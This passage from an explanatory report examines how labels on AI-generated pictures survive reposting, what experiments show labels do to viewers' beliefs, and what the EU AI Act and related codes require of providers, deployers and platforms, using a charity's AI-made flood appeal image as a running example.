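In this version, a copy has at least one disclosure only if none of the three reposts was a tightly cropped screenshot. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, the same as for the on-image label alone. The caption and metadata are still useful to people who see early copies, but any copy that has lost its on-image label has lost them too. If the charity used only a caption and metadata, 12.5% of copies would keep a disclosure, compared with about 15% if the two survived independently.

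An invisible watermark would be a better backup because it could survive a crop that removed the visible label. But platforms would have to show viewers a label for them to know about the watermark, or about the metadata that remains in 2.7% of copies.

The calculation also assumes that each repost is independent of the one before, but people tend to keep reposting in the same way. Suppose half of all chains consist only of shares that keep the caption and the other half only of screenshots that drop it. The average survival rate for one repost is still 50%, but after three reposts half of the copies have the caption, not 12.5%. An average rate can therefore hide large differences between audiences. Nearly all followers who share the charity's post with the platform's button may receive its caption, while hardly anyone in the family chats does.

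## What do labels do to the people who see them?

A label that stays attached through several reposts can still fail once it reaches a viewer. People may scroll past it, misread it, accept it but still judge by the picture, or forget it within a week. The label may also change what they think of other pictures that have no label. Most experiments measure only one or two of these effects, so findings about whether labels work can seem to conflict only because participants answered different questions.

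| Question | How researchers can test it | What it means for the flood picture |
|---|---|---|
| Do viewers notice the label? | Track their eyes, or ask afterwards whether there was a label | Does a donor see the caption at all? |
| Do they understand it? | Compare its effect on true and false posts | Does the donor conclude that the woman is invented, or that the flood is? |
| Do they believe the picture less? | Compare people who saw it with and without a label | Does the donor stop treating the picture as evidence? |
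| Do they remember the label later? | Ask again after a delay | Does the donor still know a week later? |
| Do they judge unlabelled pictures differently? | Compare ratings of unlabelled pictures by people who have and have not seen labels | Do other pictures of the flood look more genuine? |

### Do viewers notice a label?

People notice labels in a laboratory, where little else competes for their attention. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes wrongly. Labelled faces produced a stronger early brain response of a kind linked to attention, whether or not the label was correct. Participants also looked at more points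 on the labelled faces, but more briefly at each. Wrong labels produced a later response that psychologists associate with re-evaluating what one has seen. The brain responses to real and AI-generated faces did not clearly differ, so participants had little besides the label to tell them apart.

Outside the laboratory, everything else on a page can draw attention away from a label. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports an online experiment in which 58.5% of the people who had read a text with an AI source label said afterwards that it gave no source. Of the 159 who remembered a source, 135 correctly named ChatGPT or AI in general, which is only about 35% of everyone shown the label. The experiment used text, but the result is similar to that of Adena and colleagues, whose label under a news picture raised correct answers by about six percentage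 points. Neither result shows whether people overlooked the label or saw it and forgot it.

Most of the experiments described below avoid this problem by making the label hard to miss. Participants learn that a platform labels pictures, see one post at a time, or see the warning on a separate screen. They probably noticed the label, so an ordinary caption is likely to have a weaker effect.

### What do viewers think a label means?

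Readers often infer more from an "AI-generated" label than where something came from. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), participants rated 16 headlines. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. A "false" label lowered it by 9.33 points. Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical because they assumed AI had done all the work.

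The most informative test with pictures comes from Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which they presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2026. In April 2025 they showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the EU. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones, and half of each set made a true claim. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. For a third group, one in three images was mislabelled, with the label missing from some AI images and added to some human-made ones. For each post, participants said whether they believed the claim.

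If labels encouraged people to think harder, judgements of true and false posts should both have improved. They did not.

| Post | Effect of labels on belief in the claim | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Fewer people believed it | Better |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer people believed it | Worse |
| Human-made image, false claim | More people believed it | Worse |
| Human-made image, true claim | No detectable change | No detectable change |

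Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. The effects were small. People correctly judged false posts with AI images 84.9% of the time with the label and 82.1% without it.

To measure how well people told true claims from false ones, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a score called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

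H is the share of true claims a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A score of zero means that the person cannot tell true claims from false ones. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. Given participants' general tendency to answer "false", these scores roughly correspond to accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels made people worse judges overall, and it does not suggest that labels made them better. In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), Höltervennhoff explains that people "become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments".

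The mislabelled group also relied on the labels. Its members believed false posts with AI images more often than the correctly labelled group did, because some of those images had no label. People also doubted correct labels. In the correctly labelled group, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none, and 48.9% thought the platform had wrongly labelled some human-made images. Even so, 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

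The task may have exaggerated participants' reliance on the label, because the instructions asked them to identify false claims and the label was an obvious clue. The researchers also had to write the true captions for AI images themselves, because they found few posts in circulation that paired AI images with true captions.

The flood appeal belongs in the second row of the table because it uses an AI image to illustrate a real flood. The charity wants its caption to tell readers that the woman isn't real without making them doubt that people need help. This evidence suggests that if the label says only "AI-generated", some readers will doubt that too.

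### Do labels reduce belief in a picture?

Labels usually make people somewhat less likely to believe what a generated picture shows. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger drop would move an average viewer from the 50th to about the 40th percentile of the unlabelled group. The second experiment also measured how credible people found the images themselves, which fell by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels had less effect on whether people said they would share a post (0.15 and 0.11), and no statistically significant effect on whether they would comment. People who know a picture is generated may therefore still pass it on, possibly without the label.

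Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) found less benefit in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*. They showed 1,018 Dutch participants false AI-generated pictures about climate change or immigration. The pictures carried an AI label, a fact-checker's label, a note from other users or no notice. Each notice stated who had identified the picture as AI-generated and added that the post was misleading. The kinds of notice did not differ significantly overall, and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labelling had limited impact. Notes from other users worked best on the immigration pictures, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. Who labels a picture may therefore matter more when the picture supports what viewers already think.

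Labels on written arguments may do even less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans for *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Policy messages were almost equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or not labeled. This is reasonable, because a good reason for a policy is still good if software wrote it. A picture offered as evidence is different, because its value depends on a camera having been there. Experiments on text are therefore a poor guide to labels on pictures, although Gallegos and colleagues are right that disclosure alone may not change how people use AI-made material.

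Nearly all the picture experiments used false posts, so researchers could treat any fall in belief as a success, but publishers of honest illustrations cannot. These publishers also risk their reputation. Adena and colleagues found that readers who thought a news picture was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, even when the picture was a real photograph. A label slightly reduced this gap but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the picture came from. People who already distrusted an outlet may also have been quicker to suspect its pictures, so suspicion may not have caused the whole gap.

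### Does a warning remove a fake video's influence?

Viewers who accept that something is fake may still let it affect their judgement. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and watched a secretly filmed video in which he seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw an actor playing Carter, others saw a deepfake made by swapping the actor's face, and a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), where 0 meant "impossible to say".

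| Video | Warning | Mean rating of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | None | −0.29 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 |
| Deepfake | This video is a deepfake | 0.62 |
| Real actor | None | 2.18 |
| Real actor | "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 1.49 |
| Real actor | This video is a deepfake (untrue) | 1.29 |

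Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points. A specific warning removed about 63% of that increase. People who ignored or disbelieved the warning account for only part of what remained. Across the three experiments, about half of those who accepted that the video was fake still cited it as a reason for thinking the person guilty.

The general warning did not make participants more likely to think that the video they had watched was a deepfake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings for both the fake and the real one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may encourage distrust of all videos. A notice in a website's footer saying that some of its pictures may be AI-generated could have the same drawback, since it gives readers a reason to doubt every picture without identifying the AI-generated ones.

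The results have another possible explanation. John Carter does not exist, so participants could have treated the exercise as a story in which he took a bribe, much as filmgoers consider a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they accept that they cannot rule it out.

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), used a different story in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Some viewers saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". They thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did,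 but more guilty than people who had read only the briefing.

In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even the warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people like a complete account of an event, so if a warning removes the only suspect without offering another, they may keep using the accusation to explain what happened.

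Both teams used videos of people making accusations or confessions, so the size of the effect may not apply to a silent picture of a flood, but the mechanism might. A donor who reads the charity's caption knows that the woman is invented but has no other image of the village, and may still imagine waist-deep water.

### Do viewers remember the label later?

Forgetting a label is a case of source-memory failure, in which people remember information but forget where it came from. It does not necessarily leave a donor with a false belief, because a donor who has forgotten the caption may also have stopped thinking about the flood.

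*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) defines the sleeper effect as a delayed increase in the impact of a message that came with a "discounting cue", meaning a reason not to trust it. The cue initially makes the message less persuasive. Later, people still remember the message but no longer connect it with the cue, so it persuades them more than it did at first.

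Suppose 70% of people who see the flood picture without a label believe the woman in it is real, compared with 40% of those who see it with one. If belief in the labelled group rises to 50% after a week, that is a sleeper effect. If it stays at 40% while belief in the unlabelled group falls to 50%, the gap between the groups has shrunk, but this is not a sleeper effect because belief in the labelled group has not risen.

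The sleeper effect, in which people come to believe a message they first doubted, is notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate, according to Pratkanis and colleagues, who ran 16 experiments to find out when it occurs. More recent experiments, described in PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, used sensational wording to raise doubt. Readers doubted the information at first but believed it more in a later session, even when the researchers reminded them of the word "Shocking!", so forgetting the wording cannot be the whole explanation. A reminder of a clear label might work better, however, because a statement that a picture is artificial gives a much more specific reason for doubt than a sensational word does.

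The timing of a label may also matter. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, people who learn early that a source is unreliable can take this into account as they build a mental model of an event, while those who learn it afterwards store it separately, and the connection fades. The experimenters therefore had participants spend 45 minutes on arithmetic and reading before testing them. If this account is right, people should remember a label shown with the picture for longer than an explanation they find after tapping "more".

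Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect of an AI label on a still picture lasts for days. The label and warning experiments described above all measured effects in the same session. The closest test was of fact-checks of deepfake videos of politicians. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that researchers followed viewers for a week. The fact-checks made people less likely to think the videos were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling had faded by the end of the week anyway, which is the opposite of a sleeper effect.

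Altered pictures can also interfere with memories of real ones. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), people first saw original images. Those who then saw the same images unedited reported an average of 2.3 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 3.8 for those who saw AI-edited versions and 4.6 for those who saw AI-made videos of the edited versions. They were also more confident in their false memories. None of the study's four conditions included a label, so it is unknown whether one would have protected people's memories.

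A proper test of the flood picture would show it to some people with the caption and others without it, then ask separate questions about the woman, the flood and the label. It would question some people immediately and different people a week later, because the first round of questions would remind participants that the label mattered.

### Do labels make unlabelled pictures look more genuine?

Concern about the implied authenticity effect comes from research on fact-checking. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines had warnings, people believed the headlines without warnings slightly more, as if someone had checked them. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) is the most direct test of this effect for AI labels.

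In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users each saw 12 posts in random order. Six had real news photographs and six had generated or altered pictures, nearly all made with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six artificial pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". For every post, participants rated whether the event shown had really happened, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 1.

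Labels lowered the ratings of labelled pictures by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. They probably also had a small effect on unlabelled pictures. Among people who had seen labels, ratings of these pictures rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth the size of the drop for labelled pictures.

Whether the increase in belief does harm depends on which pictures people believe more. For real photographs, the increase was 0.024 and statistically significant, and it made people more accurate because the events had happened. For unlabelled artificial pictures, it was 0.011 and not significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the two increases differ. If they do, labelling generated pictures might make people slightly more likely to believe genuine photographs, such as those of a flood.

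Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that their AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, such as a real photograph with a misleading caption. A photograph of last year's flood posted as this morning's would not carry an AI label, and people may take the missing label as a sign that the post is accurate. The evidence is mixed, however, since Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines.

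The German figures allow a rough estimate of how many artificial pictures platforms must label for the benefit to exceed the cost. If s is the share with a label, the average change in how authentic artificial pictures seem is:

−0.091 × s + 0.019 × (1 − s)

The result is zero when s is about 17%. The table applies the formula to three labelling rates from the platform audits.

| Share of artificial pictures labelled | Where an audit found it | Average change in perceived authenticity |
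|---|---|---|
| 14% | Instagram, March 2026 | +0.004 |
| 33% | Likely deep fakes posted by users on four platforms, September 2026 | −0.017 |
| 61% | Test uploads to the same platforms, September 2026 | −0.048 |

This suggests that poor labelling can be slightly worse than none, but that by September platforms' labelling was generally better than none. The estimate assumes that the spillover is equally strong however many labels people see. In the experiment, half the artificial pictures had labels. The estimate also leaves out misleading captions on real photographs, which would increase the estimated harm from labelling, and the benefit to genuine pictures, which would reduce it.

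The sample is a more serious limitation. Participants' average age was 31, only 20 of the 877 were 55 or older, and they rated their internet skills at 4.3 out of 5. The relatives in the family chat may be older and less used to AI labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues also asked only whether events had happened, not whether people thought the pictures were photographs, so a viewer who recognized a picture as an illustration of a real event would have counted as believing it.

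Labelling genuine photographs might keep people from putting extra trust in unlabelled images. Pennycook and colleagues found that the extra trust in unlabelled headlines disappeared when they marked some true headlines as verified. A label such as "Taken with a camera" could do the same for pictures, though it would not show that the caption was true.

### "AI-generated" or "not a real event"?

A label can describe a picture's origin, its function or both. Each wording answers one question and leaves others open.

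| Wording | What a reader can infer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Software made the picture | Whether the event happened, and how much a person contributed |
| "Illustration" | The picture stands for a subject | Whether a camera took it, as with "photo illustration" |
| "Illustration, not a real event" | The picture is not a record | Whether AI made it, and whether anything like it happened |
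| "Illustration made with AI. This woman is not a real person." | The woman is invented and AI made the picture | Whether the flood looked like this |

The third wording suits a generated picture of a crime that nobody committed. It would be a bad choice for the flood appeal because readers could reasonably take it to mean there was no flood.

Origin labels also fit altered photographs poorly. One picture in the German experiment showed the activist Greta Thunberg holding a sign with altered wording. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that "AI-generated" might be misleading for such a picture, and that "Misleading" could be more accurate.

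Tests have not shown that one kind of wording is clearly better. In Germany, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost identical effects on belief. But smaller text under both labels said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment compared an origin label with an origin label plus a warning. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that Wittenberg and colleagues, however, found that "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. That makes "Manipulated" more useful against deliberate fakes, but it would be inaccurate and unfair on an honest illustration.

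Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, came closer to testing a label that states an image's function. In late 2024 they showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, six AI-generated images, three of low-stakes subjects such as mountains and three of high-stakes subjects such as protests. Each image had one of three labels. The shortest read "AI-generated". The second added a description of the content and the name of the AI model, and the longest also stated that the image might not accurately represent real-world events.

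Participants rated the longest label 0.7 points clearer than the shortest on a five-point scale, and 1.1 points more informative. The choice of label had no detectable effect on how believable they found the images or how willing they were to like or share them. They found the high-stakes images about 0.4 points less believable, so the subject mattered more than the label. The experiment labelled every AI image, so it could not show whether any label worked better than none. The words "may not" also leave the reader unsure, whereas the flood charity knows that the woman is invented and can say so.

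LeeYouk cites a study in which detailed disclosures on news articles led more people to check the sources but lowered their trust, even though they had said they preferred detail.

LeeYouk, a paper from November 2026, presents a system that lets people who post pictures state which parts AI made, how and why. Viewers can blur those parts, read the explanation in their place, and keep it attached when they share the post. They can also look up how an account has disclosed AI use in the past. In a study using posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, 15 creators each uploaded three posts, and 15 other people each assessed nine.

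Creators said the system helped them explain their decisions. Viewers used the explanations and became more aware that AI might have changed only part of a picture. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. This distinction is sensible, because an honest account of how someone made a picture does not prove that the event in it happened. Many participants in the larger experiments failed to make this distinction. The study had too few viewers to show how much the extra information helped, and people scrolling through a feed may not open it.

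A label can also include the reason for using AI. According to LeeYouk, Li and Lu found that people responded better to generated news pictures when the publisher said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave only a plain disclaimer. Even then, they trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph. The flood charity has a privacy reason, and if it added "to protect the people we help" to its caption, readers would also learn that real people need the money.

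## What does the law require, and where does the duty stop?

Since 2 August 2026, the law has often required publishers in the European Union to label realistic generated pictures. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI companies to mark generated pictures so that software can recognise them. It also requires organisations that use AI professionally to tell people when a picture is a deep fake. These organisations must disclose that the picture is artificial, but not whether the event happened or why they used AI.

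The article is short, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret it in 50 pages. The Commission approved them on 20 July, less than two weeks before the article began to apply. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

### Who has to mark, and who has to label?

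The provider of an image generator must put a machine-readable mark on the generator's pictures and give people a way to detect it. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has now passed.

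The deployer must tell people directly, with a label they can perceive without special tools. The flood charity therefore can't answer a complaint by pointing to the Content Credentials in its image file.

The duties depend on who used the AI system, which leaves out several people who handled the flood picture.

| Who | Role under the AI Act | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The company behind the generator | Provider | Mark the picture and make the mark detectable |
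| The charity | Deployer | Label the picture if it is a deep fake |
| The social media platform | Host | None, but the Commission encourages it to keep marks and labels |
| The supporter | Neither; did not use the generator | None |
| The news blogger | Neither; did not use the generator | None |

This approach has some odd results. If the charity had bought the finished picture from a stock-image seller, it would apparently not be a deployer, because it had no authority over how the generator was used. The contributor who made the picture professionally would have the labelling duty, although donors would see only the charity's page. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement is also not a deployer if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. But a charity remains responsible if a freelancer generates the picture on its behalf and under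 its control.

Private individuals are also exempt. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the draft guidelines as possibly covering individuals who spread deep fakes on matters of public interest. The final version instead places people outside the Act if they make deep fakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media. A charity must therefore label an honest illustration, but Article 50 does not require a private individual to label a fake image of a flood made as a prank. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional and must label them.

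An organisation can be both provider and deployer. An AI company that publishes a realistic sample picture it made with its own generator must mark the file and show people a label.

Pictures generated before 2 August 2026 do not need a label retroactively. The guidelines require a label on AI-written text published after that date, even if it was generated earlier, but they include no such rule for pictures. Read literally, they would let the charity publish a picture in December without a label because it generated the picture in July. The Commission encourages organisations to label such older pictures anyway.

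### Is the flood picture a deep fake?

The European Commission's guidelines divide the Act's definition of a deep fake into four parts, and a picture must meet all four to count as one. The guidelines state whether a cartoon of a historical event and an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower are deep fakes, but they do not test either example against each part.

| Part of the test | Flood picture | Cartoon of a historical event | Sphinx over the Eiffel Tower |
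|---|---|---|---|
| Does it closely resemble its subject? | Yes | Perhaps, if people and places are recognisable | The tower does |
| Does the subject exist, or could it plausibly exist? | Yes | Yes | No, a flying sphinx could not |
| Is the subject a person, object, place, living thing or event? | Yes | Yes, an event | The tower is an object |
| Would it falsely appear authentic or truthful? | Yes | No | No |
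| Is it a deep fake? | Yes | No | No |

Resemblance means a high level of similarity, judged by comparing the picture with its subject. The comparison is easier for a fake of a politician than for the flood picture, because the woman in it isn't real. But her face, the water and the street closely resemble things that exist.

The second part matters most for invented people. The Commission considers it enough if the subject "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because such pictures can deceive people too. A publisher could argue in court that this stretches the word "existing" too far, since in ordinary language it does not cover an invented person. The charity would gain little from that argument if its picture also resembled a real village or a real flood.

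The third part is easy to meet. People include realistic generated characters, and events include realistic scenes.

The fourth part is whether the picture would mislead someone about its authenticity or truthfulness. Authenticity is about where a picture came from and how it was made, while truthfulness is about whether what it shows is correct. The flood picture looks like a photograph of a real woman, so it falsely appears authentic even if the water really was waist-deep.

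A picture can be a deep fake even if the charity does not intend to deceive anyone. The test is objective and takes account of the picture's message, its setting and what its audience expects. A photorealistic picture is more likely to be a deep fake, but realism alone does not decide the matter. For example, the guidelines exclude a science programme in which a presenter discusses retreating glaciers in front of an AI-altered background showing the retreat. Viewers can see that the background illustrates the explanation. A donor looking at the woman with the cooking pot has no such clue unless the charity provides one.

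It makes more sense to ask first whether the picture would mislead people without its caption, and then whether the caption is good enough as a disclosure. The charity might argue instead that the caption keeps the picture from appearing authentic, so the picture is not a deep fake. But then adding a label would remove the duty to label, and the publisher could drop the label.

An exception for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works would not help much either, because it still requires disclosure, though in a less intrusive form, such as a note beside a work in an exhibition. A picture that is both creative and informative is treated as informative, so an appeal for money for victims of a real flood probably needs the ordinary label. The guidelines also do not extend the exception to realistic AI-generated video of Holocaust scenes on public social media, whereas a cartoon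 of a historical event would not be a deep fake at all.

### Why editors can skip the label on text but not on pictures

The Act has a separate rule for AI-generated text that informs people about matters of public interest. Publishers do not have to label such text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content, and if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to check the facts, not just the spelling. If the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes afterwards, the exemption no longer applies.

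The exemption for reviewed text does not extend to images. A newspaper may publish a properly reviewed AI-written article about a flood without an AI label, but it must label a deep fake printed beside the article, however carefully its picture editor checked the image. The distinction is reasonable because an editor can make a sentence accurate by checking and correcting it, but cannot make a generated picture of a flood victim show a real person. Labelling only the picture could still lead readers to think that a person wrote the article.

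### Paragraph 115 and the foreseeable audience

Under paragraph 115 of the European Commission's guidelines, a deployer deciding whether a picture is a deep fake must consider the different people who can be expected to see it, including children, older people and those who know little about AI. A picture that would mislead only these groups may still be a deep fake. The deployer cannot consider only an average, reasonably well-informed person, as a company can when deciding whether it is obvious that people are talking to a chatbot.

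The same paragraph limits the duty. Deployers "are not expected to consider potential further dissemination" by third parties beyond the audience that is reasonably foreseeable from the channels they intend to use. A company that shows a deep fake only to a website's subscribers or in a corporate newsletter does not have to assume that the general public will see it.

This is less of an excuse than it may seem, because paragraph 115 helps explain what a deep fake is. It helps decide whether a picture needs a label, but it does not set how long the label must last. The flood picture would mislead the charity's own subscribers, so it needs a label in the newsletter as well as on a public page.

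The limit matters more when the first audience would not be misled. Suppose a magazine for AI artists, in which everything is AI-made, sends its subscribers a picture of the pope in a puffer jacket. The subscribers know the picture is AI-made, so it is probably not a deep fake in that context, even though one of them might repost it. If the magazine puts the same picture on its public social media account, it can expect people who have never heard of the magazine to see it, so the picture is much more likely to need a label.

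For labels themselves, paragraph 12 sets a similar limit. Deployers with complicated distribution chains should take proportionate steps to make sure that the "targeted and foreseeable audience" sees the label clearly, for example through contracts with distributors. A charity that licenses its picture to a newspaper could require the newspaper to print the disclosure, but it has no such contract with a supporter who takes a screenshot.

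It is less clear what the charity must expect after a public post. The limit in paragraph 115 applies only to sharing beyond the foreseeable audience, and some sharing is foreseeable on a public platform. The table below applies this interpretation to the flood picture, rather than the broader one that the charity can ignore anything other people do with it. Only the newsletter closely matches an example in the guidelines.

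| Where the charity publishes | Whom it should expect to see the picture |
|---|---|
| Subscriber newsletter | Subscribers |
| Public appeal page | Donors and people who arrive from links or search engines |
| Public social media post | People of different ages and levels of AI knowledge, including some who see it only because a follower shared it |
| Public post that asks people to share it | All of these, and the followers' friends and relatives |

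The last row probably includes the family group chat, while the blogger's readers remain a doubtful case.

The Act applies to publishers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the picture, and the guidelines give a post on the open internet as an example. The Act does not apply if the picture reaches the EU only through channels the publishers could neither foresee nor control.

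Such a limit is necessary, because otherwise every picture in a closed newsletter would need a label in case somebody leaked it. But it does little to protect people who see a copy without knowing where it came from, and they are the most likely to be misled. The limit is easier to justify for the newsletter than for the charity's public post, because the charity gains attention when strangers share its appeal.

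### When and where people must see the label

People must receive the information by the time they first encounter the deep fake. The European Commission applies this to each new viewer, so the charity's duty continues after its first donor has read the caption. The duty covers occasions when someone is reasonably likely to see the picture. Paragraph 12 supports reading this as a limit on how far the charity must follow copies of the picture.

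The label must also be clear and easy to tell apart from other information. A disclosure that people can easily miss, such as one in the terms of use or under layers of menus, does not count. The charity's social media post would fail because followers must tap "more" to see the line about AI.

The caption on the charity's own appeal page is more likely to satisfy Article 50, which does not expressly require a label to be part of the image. The caption's wording is clear to anyone who reads it, but a regulator might still find it too easy to miss if it is in pale type below a large picture.

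Viewers often start watching a video partway through. If the publisher can foresee this, a notice at the start is not enough, and the label should appear again later where possible.

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of these rules, and anyone with grounds to think a publisher broke them can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower figure. If the charity counts as one and has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000. The duty applies whatever the publisher intended, but when setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate or negligent.

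### The Code of Practice and its icons

The guidelines leave publishers to work out what a good label looks like. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) is much more specific. The code is voluntary. Organisations that sign it can use it to show regulators that they comply with the law, though signing does not prove that they do. Those that do not sign have to explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information.

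Providers that sign the Code of Practice must normally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, their terms must also forbid users from intentionally stripping metadata from generated content. This could give the provider a claim against a customer who strips the metadata, but not against the supporter or the blogger, who never agreed to the terms.

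Bontcheva and colleagues provide deployers with three free icons. One pairs "AI" with the word "GENERATED", one pairs it with "MODIFIED", and one shows only "AI" so that publishers can add their own text or an interactive explanation. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood icons with an explicit word better than those without one. Signatories may design their own label instead, but the capital letters "AI" must be its main visual element unless national language law requires otherwise.

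The label should be embedded in the picture, for example in the top right corner. An overlay that appears to be on the picture is also acceptable, provided the signatory makes its best effort to account for later distribution. Viewers must be able to recognise the label immediately, without tapping anything. The flood charity's caption alone would therefore not satisfy the code. The charity would need to put an icon on the picture, and could keep the caption to explain that the woman is invented.

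An overlay that exists only in a website's design disappears when somebody downloads the file. The code addresses copying most clearly for video, where it mentions screenshots and clips as reasons to repeat the label. It also encourages signatories to work with publishers, platforms and retailers to keep labels attached, but this is optional.

Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that the icons identify content as artificial but don't indicate whether it is trustworthy. A charity that uses only the "AI GENERATED" icon could comply with the code, but the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests that some donors might still doubt that the flood happened.

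By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one section of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section had 219. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic had signed only the provider section, Black Forest Labs and the picture agency Getty Images had signed both, and Adobe had signed neither. A company that signs only the provider section must still label any deep fakes it publishes, but it has not promised to follow the code's instructions for labelling them.

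### What must platforms do with other people's pictures?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a platform is not a deployer when it only distributes pictures that other people generated. Article 50 regulates those who supply or use AI systems, and a platform does neither when it carries a user's post. The guidelines therefore "strongly encourage" platforms to preserve marks and labels but cannot require it. A platform has its own duties under Article 50 if it offers users an image generator or makes deep fakes for its own marketing.

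Article 50 requires the provider to add a mark that survives ordinary changes as far as technically feasible, and the deployer to add a label, but it does not stop a platform from discarding an image's metadata on upload.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, partly fills the gap. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to society from their services, such as disinformation in elections. Among the measures these services may use, Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent labels on realistic generated or manipulated images, audio and video, and an easy way for users to indicate such content. The article covers fakes made with any tool, so it could apply to a photograph altered by hand. But a service may be able to reduce a particular risk in another way, so the article does not guarantee a label on every deep fake.

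The Commission's 2024 election guidelines are more specific about copying and, as Sekwenz reports, recommend that labelled content keep its label when other users share it on the same platform. This helps a follower who sees the charity's post after someone shares it there, but not someone who receives a screenshot in another app.

Sekwenz also examined what platforms report doing about synthetic media. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms send "statements of reasons" to a public database to explain their moderation decisions. They filed about 153 million in the "Synthetic Media" category between 25 September 2023 and 28 April 2026.

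| Reported measure | Statements | Share of all statements in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Removing content | 129.79 million | 84.8% |
| Showing content to fewer people | 19.08 million | 12.5% |
| Labelling content | 1.42 million | 0.9% |
| Other limits on visibility | 1.16 million | 0.8% |

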